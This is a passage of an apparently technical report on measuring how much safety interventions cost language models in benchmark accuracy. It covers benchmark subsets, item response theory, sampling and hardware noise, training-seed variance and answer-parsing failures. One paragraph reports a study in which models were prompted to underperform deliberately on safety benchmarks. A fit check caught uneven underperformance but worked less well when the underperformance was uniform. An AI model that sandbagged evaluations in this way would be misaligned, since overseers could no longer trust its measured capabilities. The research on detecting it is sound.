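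The shares also depend on the prompts working properly. A fifth wording did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many of the answers were cut off, so Messing left it out. Marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

### Five questions per subject

An evaluator who takes five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects asks 285 questions. For a model at 70%, the overall score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, but each question is worth 20 points of its subject's score. A model with a true accuracy of 70% in every subject would still score 40% or less in about nine subjects and 100% in about ten.

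Comparisons before and after an intervention are just as noisy for individual subjects. Suppose 10% of answers change between right and wrong, with gains and losses equally likely in every subject. About 21 of the 57 subjects would then show a change of at least 20 points, even though the model's ability had not changed in any of them. Someone looking for worse performance in biology or law would probably find a subject that seemed to confirm it.

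Taking the same number of questions from every subject also changes how much each subject counts toward the average. Suppose law makes up 10% of a benchmark with 57 subjects, and a model scores 50% on law and 72% on each of the other subjects. Its score on the full benchmark is 69.8%. With equal numbers from each subject, law counts for only 1/57 of the average, and the expected score is 71.6%.

Weighting subjects equally also changes the measured safety cost. If unlearning lowers the score by 30 points on a subject with 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the average over all questions falls by 0.2 points and the average over subjects falls by 0.5. Both averages are valid, and some researchers deliberately weight every MMLU subject equally. But they measure different things, so an evaluator shouldn't compare a subset score of one kind with a published score of the other.

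To recover the full-benchmark average from equal numbers of questions per subject, the evaluator multiplies each subject's score by W_h, its share of the full benchmark, and adds the results. This removes the bias but increases the random error, because the five law questions now determine 10% of the score. In this example, the standard error rises to 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for 285 questions allocated in proportion to subject size. Almost half of the variance comes from the five law questions.

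A more refined method takes extra questions from categories where the marks vary most. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, a system for evaluating Chinese-language models, used a rule called Neyman allocation:

number of questions from category h ∝ W_h × S_h / √c_h

S_h is the standard deviation of the marks in category h, and c_h is the cost of one question in that category. The system first runs 5% of each category's questions to estimate S_h, then distributes the rest of the budget. Fang and colleagues report a 70% lower cost for 304 models, with a ranking correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

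The distribution of questions across strata probably explains little of that saving. For marks of 0 or 1, S_h is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 0.3 at 90%, so the best allocation differs only moderately from a proportional one. In the example with accuracies from 50% to 90%, the best allocation would lower the standard error from 3.14 to 3.11 points. The system also calculates a separate allocation for each model, whereas a safety evaluator would have to fix one allocation and give both models the same questions.

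### Which questions the software takes

Evaluators can end up with five questions per subject without planning to. According to the *CLI Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, the "limit" option sets a maximum number of questions for each task separately. MMLU consists of 57 tasks, one per subject, so a limit of 5 gives 285 questions and a limit of 200 gives at least 5,700. A fractional limit, such as 0.02, takes the same percentage of every subject, so the subset is roughly proportional.

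The option takes the first questions in each file instead of drawing them at random. This does no harm if the file is in random order. If it is ordered by topic, source or difficulty, the first five questions represent only the beginning of the file, and the score is biased. The standard error does not include this bias, and repeating the run does not reveal it, since the program takes the same questions every time. According to the reference, the option is for testing only.

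One advantage of a first-n subset is that the original and the changed model answer the same questions. The program's "samples" option is a better way to achieve this. It accepts a list of question numbers for each task, and lm-evaluation-harness' *entry points* page gives an example with questions 0, 3 and 6 from astronomy and 1, 4, 7 and 10 from anatomy. An evaluator can draw the numbers at random once, save the list, and use it for every model.

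Drawing a new subset for the changed model means the two models' answers are no longer paired by question, which reduces precision far more than stratifying can increase it. With 200 questions per model and subject accuracies from 50% to 90%, stratifying the separate draws narrows the 95% margin on the difference only from ±9.0 to ±8.7 points. Testing both models on the same 200 randomly drawn questions gives about half that margin if 10% of the answers change between right and wrong.

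### Choosing questions with earlier models' results

Some questions carry more information than others. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help tell models apart, and if two questions always produce the same mark, one of them is redundant. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber et al., 2024) used this to shrink MMLU to 100 questions. It collected the marks of 395 models, using three quarters of the models to choose the questions and the rest to test the result.

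Their method relies on *item response theory*, which test designers developed for exams such as the GRE. It describes each test taker by ability and each question by its difficulty and by how strongly the answer depends on ability. In the version used here, a model has several abilities:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β))

The list θ holds the model's abilities, α describes which of them the question requires, and a higher β means the question is harder. After estimating these values, Maia Polo and colleagues grouped questions with similar α and β into 100 clusters and kept the question nearest the center of each. A new model answers only those 100 questions, and each score is weighted by the size of its cluster. A refined version also estimates the new model's θ from its answers, predicts its success on the remaining questions, and combines the prediction with the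 weighted score.

The refined estimates differed from the full MMLU score by about 2 points on average, and by no more than 4 points for all but one of the test models. For a model that scores 70%, a random subset of 100 questions would give an average error of 3.7 points, and reducing that error to 2 points would take about 330 random questions, so the method can save a lot of work when estimating a single score.

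Later comparisons found smaller gains. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 100 models, where the methods could learn from the results of only 25 earlier models. Its own method needs no earlier results. It has a language model write a solution to every question, then clusters questions with similar solutions. The table shows the average error in points, without the refined prediction step.

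| Benchmark and approximate number of questions | Random | Clusters based on earlier marks | Item response theory | Clusters based on written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 66 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K, 264 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU, 140 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| MMLU, 700 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, 120 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, 40 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

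*Random Is Almost Enough?* found even less difference across 44 text benchmarks. With subsets of 2% to 50%, the average error was 3.47 points for random choice and 3.65 for the tinyBenchmarks method. The methods had data from only five earlier models in that test, and those that rely on such data improved when they had more. The paper's own method, BestRand, had an average error of 2.92 points. It runs five models on a random pool of questions, draws 128 subsets from the pool, and keeps the one that best reproduces the five models' scores on the whole pool.

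More elaborate predictions can do better when the new model resembles the earlier ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, chose questions that were informative about the full score but overlapped little with each other, then used regression to predict that score. With 30 or more earlier models, this gave smaller errors and better rankings than older methods on benchmarks where answers are marked right or wrong. But the predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. An evaluator who measured a real capability loss this way could underestimate it, because the regression pulls scores towards the middle.

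### Ranking two models that are close together

A subset that estimates scores accurately may not compare models accurately. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one AI agent under continuous development, treats accurate score estimates and accurate rankings as separate goals because developers use rankings to compare candidate changes.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* helps explain why estimating single scores and measuring changes are different goals. Part of a subset's error is a common shift, meaning that the subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark for all models. BestRand works mainly by reducing this shift, which already cancels in a paired comparison. Much of a better subset's improvement on single scores therefore doesn't help in a before-and-after comparison.

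In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used stored scores from several hundred models to test directly how well subsets compare two models. For each selection method and subset size, they measured how far apart two models had to score on the full benchmark for the subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time.

With 10 questions from MMLU, this difference was 20 points for random choice and 12.5 for the tinyBenchmarks method. With 500 questions, it was 2 points for both. Anchor Points, a method that clusters questions by how confident earlier models were in the correct answer, did best on very small subsets. With 10 questions, it could reliably order models about 3 to 6.5 points apart, depending on the benchmark. With 1,000 questions, it did worst, perhaps because its clusters were so uneven in size. On MMLU-Pro, the largest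 10% of clusters contained half of the questions, so 100 selected questions had to represent that half. With about 250 or more questions, random choice was competitive with every method on the three larger benchmarks.

For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing 10 questions ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 500 questions, several methods, including random choice, exceeded 90%. Similar models were harder to rank. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, every method with 25 questions needed a difference of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that.

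Ordering two models correctly 80% of the time is also much easier than detecting a safety cost. It requires a true difference of 0.84 standard errors, while finding a statistically significant difference 80% of the time requires 2.80, over three times as much. If a subset orders two models 2 points apart correctly 80% of the time, a loss would have to be about 6.7 points or larger to be detected as reliably. A ranking test also has no result for "no change", because one of the two models nearly always scores higher.

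A similar caution applies to *BenchMIRT* (2026), which the research institute Ai2 built from the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks. It used item response theory to separate two main abilities, safety and general reasoning, and 10% of the questions showed which models were strong in each nearly as well as the full set did. Yet the plain average score was slightly better at ranking models on questions held out at random. BenchMIRT predicted individual marks correctly 79% of the time, against 70% for a simple method based on each model's overall score. With 21% of its predictions wrong, it would be a poor way to identify which marks changed if a safety intervention flipped 10% of them.

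### Whether a selected subset can detect a two-point safety cost

A selected subset of 100 questions almost certainly can't detect a 2-point loss, even if the changed model behaves like the earlier ones. If 10% of answers change between correct and incorrect and all questions count equally, the minimum detectable effect is 8.9 points. Unequal weights can make it larger, because one changed answer in a big cluster may move the score by several points. Careful selection might somewhat reduce the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point loss from the 1,960 required with random selection, but the studies of single-score error don't show by how much.

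Safety interventions can also break the patterns that the selection depends on. Suppose unlearning makes a model fail about 280 biology questions in MMLU that it used to answer correctly, a true loss of 2 points. Clusters based on earlier models' results group questions that the same models tended to get right, whatever the topic, so a law question may represent a cluster with many biology questions. The changed model still answers the law question correctly, so its score does not reflect the biology losses in that cluster. In another cluster, a biology question may represent mostly law questions, and if the model fails it, the score exaggerates the loss.

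A random subset can also miss the loss by bad luck. A random draw of 100 questions would include none of the 280 about 13% of the time. But the standard error accounts for that chance, and another draw would probably include some of them. A fixed, selected subset misses the same loss every time any team uses it.

Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer hard ones correctly. A model that refuses an easy question about a toxin but solves a hard physics problem fits this description. They tested a milder version of the problem with 40 models specialized in areas such as code, biology and finance. Selecting questions directly from earlier marks became less accurate, while selecting them with item response theory suffered only slightly. This result is encouraging, but it concerns the accuracy of single scores, not of a measured 2-point difference.

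*Random Is Almost Enough?* found that every method that learned from earlier results did worse than random choice when the new models came from other families, were newer, or scored in a different range. When subsets were selected using older models and tested on newer ones, the average error was 2.27 points for the tinyBenchmarks method and 2.01 for random choice. BestRand, which uses earlier models only to choose among random subsets, still did better than random choice, with an average error of 1.73 points.

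Choosing questions by their text avoids relying on earlier marks. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coresets Before Score Sets* for 35 benchmarks and 18 recent models, and their subsets matched the full scores better than those from twelve other methods. They also warn that errors in separate abilities can cancel, so a subset can give the right overall score while its scores for mathematics and coding are both wrong. If an intervention damages only one of these abilities, the errors might no longer cancel.

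Item response theory can at least help detect when a model no longer behaves like earlier ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three 25-question tests estimated the models' main safety traits well, but the estimates depend on the models used for calibration, and future models will need a new one. The researchers also prompted models to underperform deliberately. When a model underperformed only on certain categories of question, its scores no longer fitted its estimated ability, and a statistical check caught 90% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of normal ones. The check worked less well when a model underperformed evenly on all questions, because its scores resembled those of an ordinary, weaker model.

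## How much scores change when the same evaluation or training is repeated

A standard error such as √(d/n) covers the random variation that comes from the choice of questions and from sampling one set of answers from one trained model. An evaluator can measure other sources of variation by repeating part of the work. Sampling new answers from the same model shows how much its score varies from one set of answers to another. Repeating a run at temperature zero, a setting that should give the same answer every time, shows the variation caused by hardware and software. Training again with another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, shows how much the result depends on one training run. None of these repetitions shows how the model would have done on other questions.

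### Sampling new answers from one model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more common, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token.

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen series on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. They ran every model 64 times on each benchmark at a temperature of 0.6. In a second experiment, they ran each benchmark 16 times with each of 16 random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives the lowest and highest scores.

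| Parameters | Repetition | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64 single runs | 20.0–43.3 | 13.3–36.7 | 34.3–48.0 |
| | 16 fixed seeds | 18.3–36.7 | 16.7–30.0 | 36.1–46.0 |
| 7 billion | 64 single runs | 36.7–70.0 | 26.7–53.3 | 47.0–63.6 |
| | 16 fixed seeds | 41.7–65.0 | 35.0–45.0 | 51.0–58.6 |
| 14 billion | 64 single runs | 56.7–80.0 | 33.3–63.3 | 55.6–65.2 |
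| | 16 fixed seeds | 58.1–76.2 | 38.8–58.5 | 58.8–64.4 |
| 32 billion | 64 single runs | 60.0–83.3 | 43.3–70.0 | 61.1–75.8 |
| | 16 fixed seeds | 66.7–75.0 | 50.0–60.8 | 65.0–68.9 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores in 64 runs is larger than the difference a typical evaluator would see. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of a single run is still 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on GPQA Diamond. In 61% of all pairs of its AIME 2024 runs, the two scores differ by at least two problems, or 6.7 points. An evaluator who used one of these pairs as the "before" and "after" scores would report a capability change in an unchanged model.

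Fixing the seed makes a score easier to reproduce but no more accurate. For the two smaller models, the average stopped changing after at most two runs with the same seed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model with its best seed beat the 14-billion-parameter model with its worst, 65.0% to 58.1%, although the smaller model averaged 54.4% over 64 runs and the larger one 69.2%. Giving the original and the changed model the same seed doesn't remove this random variation either, because once their texts diverge, the same random numbers select different words.

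Averaging over fresh answers does help. If s is the standard deviation of a single run, the number of runs needed for a 90% margin of ±m points is

runs ≥ (1.645 × s / m)²

Zhu and colleagues calculate that the 7-billion-parameter model needs 116 runs on AIME 2024 and 28 on GPQA Diamond for a margin of one point. This margin applies only to the questions in the test. The variance of the model's AIME score comes almost equally from variation in its answers and from differences between questions, as Wang's model of question difficulty predicts. Even with unlimited runs, an estimate of the model's ability at competition problems in general would have a 95% margin of about ±12 points, because the test has only 30 problems.

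To check that 64 runs are enough, the paper repeated the whole procedure. The averages for the four models moved by at most 1.4 points, but the second round probably reused the random numbers of the first. Two independent averages of 64 AIME runs should typically differ by about a point, yet 18 of the 20 models in the full comparison had the same AIME 2024 average both times, to the tenth of a point. If the random numbers were reused, the second round tested reproducibility, not how much scores vary by chance. The spread among the 64 individual runs is better evidence of that variation.

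Repeating an evaluation also doesn't remove bias. In the GPQA Diamond runs above, the correct answer was always option A. Moving it to another position changed the four models' averages by up to 8.6 points. Using another version of the AIME files, with diagrams described differently or left out, changed AIME averages by up to 3.9 points.

### Rerunning a model at temperature zero

A model's outputs can differ between runs even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. Many evaluators run a benchmark only once at this setting and treat the score as exact, since it involves no random draws. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of order with the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0. In BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models, swapping the second and third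 terms changes the last stored digit of the result.

Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of the paper's examples, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the software picked a different word, which could change the rest of the answer.

The order in which a computer adds numbers depends on how many requests it handles at once. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main cause of varying outputs from online services, because batch size changes with the load on the server. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on cultural values, reports that the lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs at temperature zero. With software that adds in the same order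 whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown from keeping the order fixed at 34%.

Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size affect scores by running four models in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The "up to 9%" variation in accuracy reported in their abstract is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across set-ups for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 in BF16. Because it compares different set-ups, it does not predict how much scores would vary if a team reran one set-up on the same machine. The largest difference between set-ups was greater than 9 points, since a standard deviation that large among 12 scores means that the best and worst were at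 least six problems, or 20 points, apart.

The same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points on MATH-500, though almost all of its 500 answers differed in wording between set-ups. Most wording changes don't affect the final answer, and with 500 questions the effects of the rest largely average out. Outside AIME, no model's standard deviation exceeded 2.4 points on any benchmark. The two models that don't write long reasoning stayed below 2 points even on AIME. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), the variation on AIME disappeared for all four models, but FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed.

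Zhu and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same AIME problems and found a standard deviation of 6.6 points from ordinary sampling. The 9.15-point standard deviation across set-ups at temperature zero is barely distinguishable from that, because it is based on only 12 set-ups. When a model reasons over thousands of tokens, one early rounding difference apparently has the same effect as sampling a new answer, so setting the temperature to zero does little to reduce variation. Averaging over several answers reduces both kinds of variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem in BF16, this model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across set-ups, about what fresh sampling alone would produce.

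In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times each on eight tasks of 100 to 282 questions. They kept everything under their control the same, yet on some tasks the best and worst runs differed by as much as 15 points. (The 70-point gap in their abstract is between the share of questions a model got right at least once in ten runs and the share it got right every time, rather than between two runs.) Some of the variation may come from their answer extraction, which they describe as partly hard-coded. A small Llama model run on their own computers, without the usual speed optimizations, gave the same output each time.

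Miller raised a statistical objection to temperature zero, which *GYROval* summarizes. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if its chance was above one half and always incorrectly otherwise, so the variance rises to 1/4. Sampling one answer per question gives the same total variance, 1/12 from the questions plus 1/6 from the random draws, but sampling more answers per question can reduce the 1/6. At temperature zero, the whole 1/4 comes from the choice of questions, so repeating the run doesn't reduce it.

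### Training again with another random seed

Resampling or rerunning an evaluation leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, but retraining produces a different model. The random seed affects the starting values of any newly added weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs of the same training procedure can produce models with different abilities.

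Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared training data for several weeks before discovering how much scores vary between repeated training runs. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic, at temperature zero. The original Qwen model, with about 35 billion parameters, scored 77.2. The fine-tuned versions scored lower, and the researchers built five more datasets to fix this. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed.

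| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Scores from the repeated training runs span 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe that the study had measured in single runs. The paper calls this variation roughly twice as large as the usual sampling interval for a test of this size, ±3.4 points, but that compares the full range of scores with half the width of the interval. The standard deviation is 4.4 points for training and about 1.7 for the choice of questions, a ratio of about 2.5.

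Three runs are very few for estimating a spread, and the paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the lower end is above 1.7, but the interval assumes bell-shaped variation, and two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure. The overall score averages three areas, and the fall in logic accounts for most of the drop. The answer options in the logic test are true, false and unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace a seed-driven collapse in one model on this test to a shift from "true" to "unknown", which they do not regard as a loss of reasoning ability. They leave open whether the model's architecture, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, makes it more sensitive to the seed.

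Other results of the training varied much less. All three models reasoned in Greek, with typical lengths of 132 to 152 words. A safety fine-tune might likewise produce the intended refusals every time while its effect on utility varies, though the study did not test this.

In a more extreme case, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems the models had failed in all 16 attempts (*Projected Distillation*). Three runs of their method with different training seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Sampling new answers from one trained model typically gave a standard error of only about 0.6 points on the larger benchmarks. That error excludes variation between training seeds, so reporting 31.1% with that error bar would give a precise score for one model but a poor estimate of the method's performance.

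Not all training is so unstable. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the starting weights in half of them and the data order in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also varied more between successive checkpoints, the copies saved during training. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points. Testing several late checkpoints can therefore give a first estimate of training noise without training more models. But this evidence comes from training from scratch, and checkpoints from one good run would not show whether another seed would fail.

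### A safety fine-tune trained once

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on refusals once, tests it on 1,000 questions, and finds a loss of 5 points. If 10% of the answers flip, the margin of error for the paired comparison is about ±2 points, so the loss in this model is well established. But the refusal data may not have caused it. The loss may have come from the random seed, and a second run on the same data with a different seed might have shown no loss.

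The variance of a measured cost, taken as an estimate of what the *method* costs, has three parts:

variance ≈ τ²/K + ω²/n + σ²/(n × K × R)

Here K is the number of separately trained models, n is the number of questions, and R is the number of answers sampled from each model per question. τ² is the variance between training runs, while ω² and σ² are the question and answer variances from Miller's formula. The original model adds its own answer variance but contributes nothing to τ², because nobody retrains it.

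With one training run, K is 1, and asking more questions does not shrink the first term. If τ were 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, the margin on the method's cost would be ±8.8 points with 1,000 questions and still ±8.6 with all of MMLU. A single run also gives no estimate of τ, so the ordinary error bar leaves it out and is too narrow. In the Greek study, the models trained with seeds 42 and 43 came from the same recipe but scored 7.5 points apart. That difference exceeds the ±4.8 points expected between two independent test scores, so it would be significant on a standard test.

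A safety intervention may be more stable than this Greek fine-tune, which used about 59,000 examples to change the language of a model's reasoning. A short fine-tune on refusals may have a much smaller τ. Steering in a direction computed from fixed examples involves no training seed, though other examples might give a different direction. But a team that trains only once cannot know how much its results would vary if it repeated the training. The same problem affects comparisons between methods, such as the one in *Safety Tax*, which uses single training runs.

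With a τ of 4.4, a team would need about seven training runs to detect a true 5-point loss 80% of the time, and about 38 to detect a 2-point loss as reliably. These counts don't allow for any error from the questions. Comparing two retrained methods takes twice as many runs for each method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos considered that many runs impractical for most of their comparisons, but one effect of 6.9 points held up. They had estimated it across 15 separately trained models, although it was smaller than the gap between their seeds.

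### Whether questions or training matter more

Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the Greek study in *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark of how well models understand images and video, mostly from fixed cameras. They conclude that the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on five tasks, three times each with different seeds, and found standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.42 points. For the same model and tasks, the 95% margins from the choice of questions were ±2.3 to ±7.6 points.

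The word "seed" hides the difference between these experiments. Bhat and colleagues reran one finished model at temperature zero, where the seed has no random draws to control, and they had turned off written reasoning, which leaves less room for rounding differences to grow. They trained no models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept the questions fixed and trained new ones. Both conclusions can be right, because they answer different questions:

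| What the claim is about | Varying answers count | Choice of questions counts | Training seed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One released model, on the tested questions | yes | no | no |
| One released model, on similar questions | yes | yes | no |
| A training method, on the tested questions | yes | no | yes |
| A training method, on similar questions | yes | yes | yes |

A company deciding whether to ship a safeguarded model needs to know how that particular model performs. If an unlucky seed made it worse at mathematics, its users get the worse model, even if another training run would have gone better. The company therefore needs enough questions and, where the model writes long answers, several answers to each. Researchers who write that a kind of safety training lowers scores by five points are making a claim about a method, usually one that extends beyond the benchmark. They also need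 several training runs, which more questions or answers cannot replace.

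## When a model's output stops matching the few-shot format

Sampling more answers or training more models averages out random error, but it doesn't fix a marking program that consistently fails to find the model's answer. A safety intervention can cause this failure by changing how a model ends its answers, even if the model solves as many problems as before.

### How solved examples set the form of an answer

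A language model continues a text with whatever is probable given what came before. If a prompt contains eight solved problems that each end with "The answer is" and a number, the model is very likely to write the same phrase after it works through the ninth. The examples compete with endings the model learned in training, such as putting the result in a box or closing with a friendly sentence.

A model predicts the steps that work out Janet's $18 a day separately from the words that report it, so an intervention can change the wording without changing the arithmetic. When the software always picks the most probable token, a slight change in probabilities can be enough to change the wording. Suppose that at the start of the last sentence the model gives "The" a probability of 50% and "So" 46%. If training on refusals shifts these to 47% and 49%, the model writes "So Janet makes $18 a day"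 instead of "The answer is 18". Many answers reach their last sentence in a similar way, so one small shift can change many endings at once.

Even unmodified models of similar size differ widely in how often they follow a requested answer format. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, told three models to end their GSM8K answers with four hash marks and the number. Tülu-3-8B did so in 99.9% of its answers, Qwen2.5-7B in 84.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in only 1.6%. A program that accepted only the requested format would have scored Llama at about 1%. Qian and He's program looked for the answer in several formats in turn, and Llama scored 78%.

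Geng, Gentilini and colleagues (2026), in *ZIP2ZIP++*, measured how modifying a model can stop its output from matching the template. To improve efficiency, not safety, they retrained models to read and write repeated token sequences as single new tokens, which shortens the text. The table compares an earlier version of the method (zip2zip) and the improved one (ZIP2ZIP++) with a control model fine-tuned on the same data without compression. The prompts showed two solved GSM8K problems, and the template was again four hash marks and a number.

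| Version of Phi-3.5-mini | Correct in any form | Correct and in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 75% | 37% |
| zip2zip | 36% | 4% |
| ZIP2ZIP++ | 68% | 22% |

The control put half of its correct answers in the template, ZIP2ZIP++ about a third, and zip2zip a ninth. ZIP2ZIP++ therefore appears to score about 16 points below the control if only answers in the template count, and 7 points below if any form counts. The training seed also affects how often correct answers use the template. When Geng and colleagues trained ZIP2ZIP++ again with another seed, the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points while the share of correct answers in the template rose by 4.1.

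### Ways to lose a correct answer

A *missing marker* leaves the answer in the text but not where the program looks for it. Qian and He asked models for boxed answers to 1,000 problems from MATH and found no box in 2.6% of Qwen's outputs, 4.9% of Tülu's and 27.7% of Llama's. They marked all of these wrong, so Llama scored 47%, although 65% of its boxed answers were right. Some of Llama's unboxed outputs may have hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching an answer.

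Evaluators limit the length of outputs to save computing time, and because the answer usually comes last, the limit can cut it off. This is called *truncation*. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, gave models simple tasks such as adding or sorting a list of numbers. A limit of 1,024 tokens lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 72.2% to 53.5%, and that of Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 69.5% to 44.3%. Without the limit, both models wrote more than 6,000 tokens on average. With it, Phi-4-reasoning still averaged 1,013, so most of its outputs probably reached the limit, and the program that extracts answers presumably found many of the correct ones in the middle of the text. If a safety intervention makes a model discuss possible harms before it answers, its outputs get longer, and under a tight limit this looks like a loss of arithmetic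 ability.

*Endless repetition* usually stops only at the same limit. Srivastava and colleagues classified about 5,000 outputs by hand and found that under 2% failed to stop properly, for example by repeating one character. If the repetition starts before the model states its result, no extraction rule can help. If it starts afterwards, a rule that takes the first marked answer still works, but a rule that takes the last number may not.

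Few-shot prompts also encourage the model to follow its answer with an invented question, because that continues the prompt's pattern of questions and answers. To prevent this, evaluators often set a *stop string*, a piece of text at which the software ends the output. A badly chosen stop string can cut off the answer.

Both problems occurred together in November 2023, when Hugging Face added DROP, the reading test with many questions per passage, to its public ranking of open models. Most models scored below 10 out of 100. A user wrote in the discussion of Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) that Mistral 7B had answered the first question correctly, with "10", and then made up a passage about the New Orleans Hornets, a basketball team.

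According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on the episode, the stop string was a full stop, which cut a decimal answer such as 12.25 to 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. After a whole-number answer, the model kept generating until the first full stop, which often came in the middle of an invented passage. The score measured the overlap in words between the output and the reference answer, so every extra word lowered it. Better models were affected more because they imitated the few-shot pattern more faithfully. The program also didn't recognise a number followed by a line break, so a correct 10 failed to match the reference answer 10.

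When Hugging Face cut the stored outputs at the first line break and rescored them, the DROP results agreed well with those on other benchmarks. But rescoring could not recover the lost decimals. A full fix would have required rerunning more than half of the questions, for an update that had already taken eight years of GPU time. It would also have required new scoring code, because the existing code reproduced the official DROP rules. Hugging Face removed the benchmark instead.

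Invented questions can still cause scoring errors. In the experiments of Geng and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter control model answered correctly and then started an unrelated problem in 275 of 1,319 GSM8K outputs. It scored 49% under a rule that took the last number in the output, but 70% under a rule that preferred the number after the hash marks when there was one. The second rule changed no other model's score by more than half a point. Because the affected model was the control, the first rule would have made the modified models look far too good in comparison.

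An *empty output* occurs when the model ends its turn immediately. A *refusal* is fluent text without an answer, and it is the first thing to look for after safety training. A refusal can be scored as an ordinary wrong answer instead of a parse failure. For example, if a model writes that it cannot advise on selling 9 eggs, a rule that takes the last number extracts 9 as the answer.

### What parse failures do to a score

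Let a be the share of questions that the model solves and f the share of outputs in which the program finds no answer. If the program marks these outputs wrong, and failures are equally common on solved and unsolved questions, a share 1 − f of the solved questions still earns a mark:

measured accuracy = a(1 − f)

In the following examples, the model solves 75% of the questions both before and after the intervention.

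| Parse failures before → after | Score before → after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% → 20% | 73.5% → 60.0% | loss of 13.5 points |
| 12% → 2% | 66.0% → 73.5% | gain of 7.5 points |

If a stays fixed, the false loss is a times the rise in f, so it is larger for more accurate models. The same rise from 2% to 20% would lower the score of a model that solves 90% of the questions by 16.2 points, and that of a model that solves 30% by 5.4. The loss is very small when a model solves almost none of the questions. Qian and He stopped Tülu-3-8B's reasoning after 256 tokens and prompted it for a boxed answer. Only 0.09% of its outputs were unreadable on MATH, but 59% were on 60 harder competition problems from 2025. This hardly affected its score on the harder problems, because it solved only about 1% of them even with 1,024 tokens.

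The false loss of 13.5 points is a bias, so adding questions narrows the margin of error around it but doesn't remove it. If the two models solve the same questions and their parse failures are independent, their marks differ on about 16% of questions. The 95% margin of error for the paired comparison is then ±7.4 points with 100 questions, ±2.0 with all of GSM8K and ±0.6 with all of MMLU.

### When hard questions fail more often

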